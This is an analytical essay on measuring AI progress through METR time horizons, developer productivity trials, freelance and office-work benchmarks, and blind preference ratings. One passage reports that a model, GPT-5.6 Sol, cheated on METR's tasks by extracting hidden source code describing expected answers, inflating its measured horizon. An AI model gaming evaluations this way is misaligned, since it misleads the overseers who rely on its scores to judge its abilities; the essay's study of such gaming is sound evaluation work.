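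GPT-5's step crossed most of that flat stretch. We can roughly correct for this by counting only the growth outside it. GPT-4's step then covers 9 seconds to 2 minutes, which is 3.7 doublings. GPT-5's covers 30 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 2.2 doublings, or 2.8 with the revised figure. This correction makes GPT-4's step the larger one again, but it is crude, because difficulty may rise at different rates below 2 minutes and above 30.

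I wouldn't use time horizons to decide which step was larger, but they make it hard to argue that GPT-5 was a minor improvement on GPT-4. GPT-5 did as well on tasks of a few hours as GPT-4 did on tasks of a few minutes.

### Why small gains in reliability can add a lot of length

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. Setting this to 50% gives

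n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that is 99% reliable on each step has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of 0.9 percentage points, even though the model can now do tasks ten times as long.

When p is close to 1, n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Of the three units used earlier for MMLU, the share of errors removed therefore matters most for long tasks.

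Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argued from this arithmetic that task length can grow exponentially even as the gains on each step shrink. They also tested models on a long but very simple task. The model got a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. It then got the words one at a time and had to keep a running total of their numbers. This required only looking up each number and adding it, without planning or outside knowledge.

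When GPT-5 got all the words at once and could reason before answering, it could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would be right on 99.99% of them and Claude 4 Sonnet on 99.95%, a difference that hardly any ordinary benchmark could detect.

But other runs of the experiment showed that the steps were not independent. When they answered without reasoning, most of the smaller models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 steps without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69.

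This is partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the conversation history, and the more they planted, the worse the models did on the hundredth step. Very large models had the same problem. It may be a side effect of pretraining, since the most likely continuation of a long series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer. Qwen3 reasoning models kept their accuracy even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

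Steps can also depend on each other in a way that helps the model. The formula assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, but a programmer who runs some code and sees it crash can fix it. In its original paper, METR attributes the growth in time horizons partly to models becoming better at adapting to their mistakes. A model that improves in this way could finish much longer tasks without making fewer errors on each step.

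The running total is also an artificial task. It has only one correct plan, and the sums could in principle be done in parallel. Doing well on it is necessary for long work, as Sinha and colleagues point out, but not sufficient. The arithmetic explains how small gains can let a model finish much longer tasks, but it can't be used to predict the length of real tasks that a particular model can finish.

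### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to METR's results. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

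Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work, so stringing together two one-day tasks doesn't give it a two-day horizon.

The model has only one parameter per agent, and in early 2025 it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. It also predicts the horizon at any other level of reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 25%, which is not far from the predicted 32% given how noisy the data are.

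The half-life model fits later language models less well. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon. On METR's curve, GPT-5 has a 24% chance of finishing a nine-hour task, compared with 6% under the half-life model. Success on long tasks falls more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord found the same for people. Those in METR's data had a success rate of about 50% at an hour and a half, which should have meant about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%.

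Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that by 2026 Ord had stopped assuming a constant hazard rate and concluded that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment if nothing has gone wrong so far. If so, an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

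Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish that an agent's failure rate declines during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate on one-hour tasks is 55%. If every task had the same half-life, the rate would fall to 9% on four-hour tasks. Here it is 25%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier kind. The failure rate seems to decline even though it is constant on every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

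Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate stays constant within each task, four successes in a row on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a four-hour task, even if some tasks are easier than others. The horizon for succeeding four times out of four should then be a quarter of the ordinary one, but an analysis that Zhao cites found that it was shorter by a factor of less than 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord later concluded.

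Even this assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task, an assumption METR's data can't test. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on artificial tasks with two open reasoning models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect.

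This uncertainty matters most for high reliability. The half-life model would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of two minutes, but nobody has measured that horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar.

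### When models outgrow the tasks

An estimate of a 50% horizon is most reliable when there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. By early 2026, few longer tasks were left. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, then lowered it to about 12 hours in March after correcting a statistical mistake. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

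METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks, and The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The January revision had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the revised set nearly saturated.

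Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally but still considered Claude Opus 4.6 a surprise. In January, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours, Cotra had predicted a record of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had achieved more than a third of the predicted increase.

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks absurdly large when measured in hours. It added almost seven hours to a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which would make one update in early 2026 a bigger advance than everything from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. The step was 1.2 doublings, compared with 13 for everything before it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, a problem that also affects the ECI.

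Doublings are still a better unit than hours. If models fail long tasks through many small errors, each doubling corresponds to halving the error rate, whereas an extra hour means something very different at ten minutes than at ten hours. But the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests that doublings aren't equal either. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the true step between them could range from almost nothing to more than tenfold.

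Estimates for earlier models also relied on few tasks. The leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that noise in them might inflate the best models' 50% horizons, and that correcting for it could lower these horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible. The same noise probably makes 80% horizons too short. METR also averages only the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts increases the estimated task lengths and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

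In ErnestScribbler's analysis, however, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the ratios between generations stay the same. The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for comparing generations, as the January revision showed. A bias that grows with task length would also affect the comparison, for instance if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

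In June 2026, cheating became a larger source of uncertainty than any of these. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
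| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. When a model cheats, we can't tell whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may be too strict. Excluding such attempts is not much better, because doing so removed all the results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

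Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but didn't try to estimate a horizon. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks, but thought the results were consistent with roughly on-trend improvement.

### Longer and messier tasks

In November 2026, METR replaced the plot with a version that includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that such progress is becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human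 completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 11 times GPT-5's revised figure. The two models came out 392 days apart, which implies that the horizon doubled every 112 days, or 3.7 months. That agrees well with the reported trend, although the tasks are different. The horizon grew by a smaller factor from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it did so in less than half the time.

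These horizons depend on reasoning and tools as well as on the weights. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on answering without writing out any working. Its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. The tasks differ too much from METR's for a direct comparison with the working week, but the result suggests that what models can do without extra inference compute is also improving quickly.

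Nearly all of METR's original tasks come with complete instructions, involve no other people and have a result that a program can score. Most jobs are messier, and METR found in its original paper that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its set. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

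The November tasks included some that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But there are too few of these tasks to work out a doubling time.

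OpenAI reported that same week that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. The investor Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal describes, estimated 80% horizons for such work from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 to 41 times as long. Some of that gap may come from different definitions of success, since an employee can reject work that would pass an automatic test.

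## Do higher scores show up in real work?

A more direct test than Naam's estimates is to time people doing some of their work tasks with a model and some without. METR tried this in early 2025.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. They were allowed to use it on 136 of the 246 jobs, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

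The programmers had to define each job before the coin flip. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or changes submitted, which AI can increase without getting more work done, for instance by writing wordier code.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the jobs took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers predicted reasonably well which jobs would take long, so their mistake was mainly about AI's effect. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

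The programmers accepted less than 44% of what the AI wrote and spent about 9% of their time checking it and cleaning it up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR's time horizons make the slowdown less surprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, measured against people who were new to the code. The jobs in the trial took about two hours on average and would have taken a newcomer much longer, so the model probably couldn't have finished most of them alone. Even so, Obsolete, which had defended GPT-5 against its critics, conceded that the trial raised questions about how well benchmarks reflect useful work.

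METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per job by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. They run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase in time for the returning programmers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

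METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the people and jobs that AI helped most were missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One didn't finish any of the jobs that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to say no. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one job had taken.

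*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports METR's suspicion. It estimated a saving of 6% overall but 12% on jobs where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot, which are the ones they were most likely to hold back. METR's progress report for that winter stated that newer models seemed to "cause material acceleration". That is plausible, but METR called the February data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the acceleration.

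Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial showed how wrong people's estimates can be. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial in which it slowed programmers down. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value isn't the same as speed, but METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

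### Code that passes its tests

On SWE-bench Verified, a fix only has to pass the tests, but the maintainers who decide which changes a real project accepts also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes by GPT-5 and four Claude models, without telling them who wrote each one.

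The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when the tests did.

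Some of the rejected fixes broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written, which was more common with GPT-5 than with the Claude models. A human contributor could have responded to the maintainers' comments and tried again, but the models got only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 problems, it found only one where a good fix had failed the tests. OpenAI found many overly strict tests, but it looked for them among the tasks that models keep failing. If overly strict tests are concentrated among those tasks, the two findings don't conflict.

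If maintainers rejected half of every model's passing fixes, the ratio between two models' scores would stay the same, so the benchmark could still compare generations. It would exaggerate progress only if the share of rejected fixes grew. METR found that scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the fixes, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that set records when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The results are strong evidence that test scores overstate how much code is ready to use, but weak evidence that they overstate the rate of improvement.

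### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It contains 240 projects, mostly samples of past work bought from freelancers. Each includes a written brief, any files needed for the work, and the result a professional produced. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, another for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

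Trained human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well as the professional. The AI agent Manus had the highest rate, 2.5%, at the launch in October 2025. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives GPT-5's rate as 1.7%.

| Model or agent | Scores published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
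|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

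The November scores, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, also show that version numbers are a poor guide to the size of an improvement. Going from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 added 56 projects, more than the 46 added by going from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

Better scaffolds account for part of the rise since 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the setup for the July scores, also reported in Import AI (2026). Each model had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent played a demanding client and sent the work back for improvement. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it cost more to run. Comparing two models from the same round of tests is therefore safer than comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 across rounds.

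The Center for AI Safety also used the projects to test the assumption behind METR's time horizons, that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. It didn't hold for these projects. Models did no worse on the longer ones and still couldn't do some short ones, such as transcribing music. METR's method may work well for programming, but it can't be used to predict which freelance jobs a model can do.

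Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice the rate from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. An AI judge would have ranked the models correctly but made progress look far faster than it was.

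### Office tasks compared with experts' work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) reports much more favorable results. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. OpenAI chose occupations that have the highest total wages and consist mostly of digital work. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own jobs, and other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

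Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that, across 220 tasks, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* lists 38.8% for GPT-5, 34.1% for o3 and 12.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4o but less than five points ahead of o3. The academic benchmarks show a similar pattern. In later results, the best model reached about 74%.

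GPT-5 did acceptable work on 39% of GDPval's tasks but only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, probably mainly because the kinds of work differ. Many GDPval tasks require a document, spreadsheet or presentation, while many of the freelance projects involve design, video, audio or 3D work, which requires programs that models still use badly.

File formats affect GDPval's results too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of the time on PDFs but 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. A different mix of formats could have put GPT-5 ahead overall.

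OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has no GDPval score. A related test, GDPval-AA, compares models' work and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. Fable 5 scored 1932, Opus 4.8 scored 1890 and GPT-5.5 scored 1769, according to figures CodingFleet copied from Anthropic's June announcement. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5's 42-point lead over Opus 4.8 means its work would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Yet Fable 5 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8.

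These results are consistent with each other. The Remote Labor Index's automation rate counts only work that meets a professional standard, and most of the work by both models fell short of it. When little of the work meets the standard, a modest improvement in overall quality can double the amount that does. The automation rate is the relevant measure for someone who wants finished work, but someone who plans to revise the work anyway may notice only the modest improvement.

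### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics avoids many of these difficulties, because a proof is either correct or not. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result had been that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result, on unusually large gaps, improved part of a formula that had stood for over 80 years.

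A more famous case is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites its resolution as an example of AI directly speeding up research.

Results like these can't come from memorised answers, because no answers existed beforehand. They show that a model, with whatever tools, computation and human help it had, can contribute something new to mathematics. But we can't tell from a success how many other problems the model failed to solve, or whether its predecessor would have succeeded with as many attempts.

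*FrontierMath Erdős* is more useful for comparing models because it counts failures and gives every system the same budget. But GPT-6 Astra's lead there, two solved problems to none, is too small to show how much better it is.

Solving 3% of open problems is valuable in mathematics because a computer can check the proofs and discard the failures. An accountant who got 3% of the books right would be useless, since somebody would have to redo all of them to find the correct ones. This is why the same model can solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier and still produce acceptable work on only about a fifth of freelance projects.

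### Why the national figures have hardly moved

The economist Jason Furman thinks AI has begun to raise American productivity slightly, though in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) he called the signs "debatable and not large". He estimated that the AI boom had raised US GDP by about 0.6%, through spending on data centres and the rise in share prices. This estimate measures how much people are spending because of AI, and would be the same if the models were useless.

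Productivity has been growing faster, but AI is probably not the main reason. Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s (Economic Innovation Group, 2026). CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts recent growth at about 2.5%, but finds that it no longer looks like a technology boom after adjusting for how intensively businesses use their workers and equipment. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Fortune (2026) reported that total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses all its inputs, not just labour, had barely grown since a surge after the pandemic.

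The statistics may miss some benefits. RAND points out that GDP largely leaves out the value of free services such as chatbots. But executives may also overestimate what AI does for them, as the programmers did. About 750 executives in an Atlanta Fed survey reported larger gains than researchers could find in measures such as company revenue. The researchers suggested that the extra output was still to come.

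Slow adoption can explain much of the delay. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Suppose a third of the economy uses AI seriously, on a tenth of its work, and saves 20% of the time on that work. The total saving is 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.7% of all working time. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would be very hard to detect in figures that have recently moved by a whole point for other reasons.

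Firms may also have to reorganise before they gain much. Testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compared AI with the electrification of factories. Factories had been laid out around a central engine that drove every machine by belts, and the largest gains from electricity came only after owners learned to redesign production. Fortune (2025) reported that economists at the Federal Reserve made a similar point in August 2025, writing that "The main hurdle is diffusion".

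A model may not be worth its cost until it succeeds often enough. Suppose a client first gives every project in the Remote Labor Index to a model, for $150 each, and hires a freelancer whenever the result isn't good enough. Freelancers charge an average of $633 per project. If the model is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, a success rate of 15.8% saves the client about $100 per project in freelancer fees, which is less than the model costs. At 41.3%, the client saves about $261 and comes out ahead. The client breaks even at about 24%, or higher if you include the time spent checking the work. A model could therefore improve from 2% to 20% with almost no effect on the market for such work, while the next 20 points might change it a great deal.

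### Outcomes that can compare two models

Comparing two models on real work requires giving them the same work under the same conditions. National productivity figures don't allow this comparison because businesses use many models at once and change them often. Neither do METR's trials, which compared working with AI to working without it and let the programmers choose their tools.

The Remote Labor Index, GDPval and METR's study of code reviews all give results for named models, but none of the scores above are for GPT-3 or the original GPT-4. They therefore can't show whether the step to GPT-5 improved performance on real work as much as the step to GPT-4 did. The closest is GDPval's score for GPT-4o, which came out 14 months after GPT-4.

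A randomised trial could compare two successive models by assigning one of them at random to each job a programmer does, but it would have to be very large. METR's first trial, with 246 jobs, could measure the effect of AI only to within about 18 points either way. Reducing that to five points would take roughly 3,200 jobs, because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of jobs. METR's programmers worked on their jobs from February to June 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 in that time.

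## Why might people miss an improvement that tests record?

GPT-4 scores only 13 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but that improvement astonished early ChatGPT users in 2023. GPT-5 scores 21 points above GPT-4o, yet thousands of GPT-4o users asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back.

Some critics noticed the improvement and were disappointed anyway. Understanding AI judged GPT-5 at least as capable as any model it had tried, but not the breakthrough that people expected from the name. Other people noticed no improvement, or thought ChatGPT had got worse. No single explanation fits all these reactions.

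### Many small steps

People tend to compare a new model with the last one they used. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, only 3 points more than o3's 147, which can explain why programmers and researchers who used o3 every day were unimpressed. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o users should have been delighted, but they complained the loudest.

Frequent releases make each step smaller. In Epoch AI's data, ten models set new records after GPT-4, ending with GPT-5, by an average of 2.4 points each. GPT-5 itself raised the record by 2.5 points. The next seven records, ending with Claude Fable 5, added 12 points in total, and the largest step was 3.2 points. GPT-4 held the record for about a year, while the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

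Obsolete argued that GPT-4 would have been "dead on arrival" in 2025. By then, at least 136 newer models beat it on a composite of leading benchmarks, where GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. Someone who tried every new model in between could have followed all of that progress without noticing a large improvement at any one step.

Frequent releases can't be the whole explanation, because some of the steps were large. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, released in September and December 2024, each raised the ECI record by at least 6 points, and together they account for over half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. People who used these models had a good chance of noticing the difference.

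If small steps hide progress, putting old and new answers side by side should reveal it. OpenAI published a page comparing how GPT-1, GPT-2, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered 14 prompts. The first prompt asks what the model would say to a future OpenAI model. GPT-1 produced a confused fragment of dialogue, and GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that drifted off topic. The GPT-3 model wrote a short, polite greeting. GPT-4 started with a disclaimer that it had no personal desires and then listed five topics. GPT-5 opened with questions for the future model, such as "What did we get wrong?"

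The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-3 is easy to see in their answers to this prompt. GPT-4's and GPT-5's answers differ mainly in manner, and some readers may prefer GPT-4's. The prompt has no wrong answer, and skill in mathematics or programming doesn't affect how well a model responds to it.

Asterisk's *Growing Up Overnight* similarly compared earlier models, using "completely subjective personal judgements from untrained people". This is a reasonable way to study perceived progress, as long as some prompts are too hard for the older model.

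### Most people used the weaker model

Few people had used a reasoning model before GPT-5 came out. Soon after the launch, the share who used one on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, according to figures from Altman that Willison (2025) quoted. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) gave this limited earlier use as the reason the public's reaction was so far from what OpenAI had expected.

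These figures are daily, so they leave out people who used o3 once a week. Still, on a given day after the launch, about 93% of free users didn't use the kind of model that had produced GPT-5's best scores.

Fast models score much lower than reasoning models. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on the ECI, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model released 12 days later, scores 143.6. The 15-point gap is about a year's progress at the recent rate, and it puts GPT-5.5 Instant roughly level with o1, which was almost a year and a half old by then. Two people who disagreed in May 2026 about how good ChatGPT had become could both have been describing their experience accurately if they used different models.

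However, the fast models had improved too. GPT-5.5 Instant is 15 points above the GPT-4o of May 2024, slightly more than the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. People who used only fast models therefore got an improvement about as large as the one that made GPT-4 famous, but over two years instead of a few months. The choice of model also doesn't easily explain the reaction of experts such as the mathematician Daniel Litt, who noticed no improvement in mathematical work and presumably knew how to turn on the reasoning model.

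### How blind preference tests work

A blind test removes the influence of a model's name and reputation. On Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The answers appear together, so the vote doesn't depend on what the visitor remembers of an older model or on which model ChatGPT would have chosen.

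Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that one competitor beats another. On the scale that chess players use, a model whose rating is Δ points higher wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

| Lead in points | Share of votes won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A lead of 100 points sounds large, but it means that voters still prefer the lower-rated model in more than a third of comparisons.

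A simple model shows why even a big improvement may produce a small lead. Suppose a new model gives better answers to a share s of the prompts and equally good answers to the rest, where voters choose at random. When one answer is better, voters pick it with probability q. The new model then wins

P = sq + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2 + s(q − 1/2)

Suppose the new model is better on 10% of prompts and votes on the rest split evenly. If voters always recognise the better answer, the new model wins 55% of the votes, a lead of about 35 Elo points. If they recognise it 70% of the time, it wins 52%, a lead of about 14 points. If they can only guess, the lead is zero, however much the model has improved.

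A small lead may therefore mean that the models are almost equally good, that the prompts were too easy to reveal a difference, or that the voters could not tell which answer was better.

### Little room to improve on everyday questions

Arena (2026) presents its main text ranking as showing which model is best at "everyday chat". On 22 November 2026, after more than nine million votes, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, had 1,503. By the formula, a 24-point gap means that voters would prefer Gemini to the nine-month-old Claude model only 53% of the time.

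Anthropic's own models are even closer together. Claude Opus 4.6 has 1,503 points, Fable 5 has 1,504 and Fable 5.2 has 1,502. These differences are probably noise, since a copy of the spring table in CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* gives Opus 4.6 a margin of error of 6 points either way, based on about 13,000 votes. Yet Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many freelance projects as Fable 5 in the Remote Labor Index, so whatever improved hardly affected how people rated its chat answers.

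OpenAI's older models show a similar mismatch. Arena gives only their ranks, out of 427 models.

| Model | ECI | Text Arena rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 307 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 236 |
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 248 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 96 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 119 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 150 | 113 |

Arena voters clearly prefer GPT-5 to the original GPT-4, which is consistent with the models' ECI scores. But o1-mini ranks below the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on Arena despite scoring 8 points higher on the ECI, and GPT-4.5 ranks above both o3 and GPT-5. Reasoning models seem to gain much less on Arena than on benchmarks. We can't tell how much less from the ranks alone, because a few Arena points may separate dozens of models.

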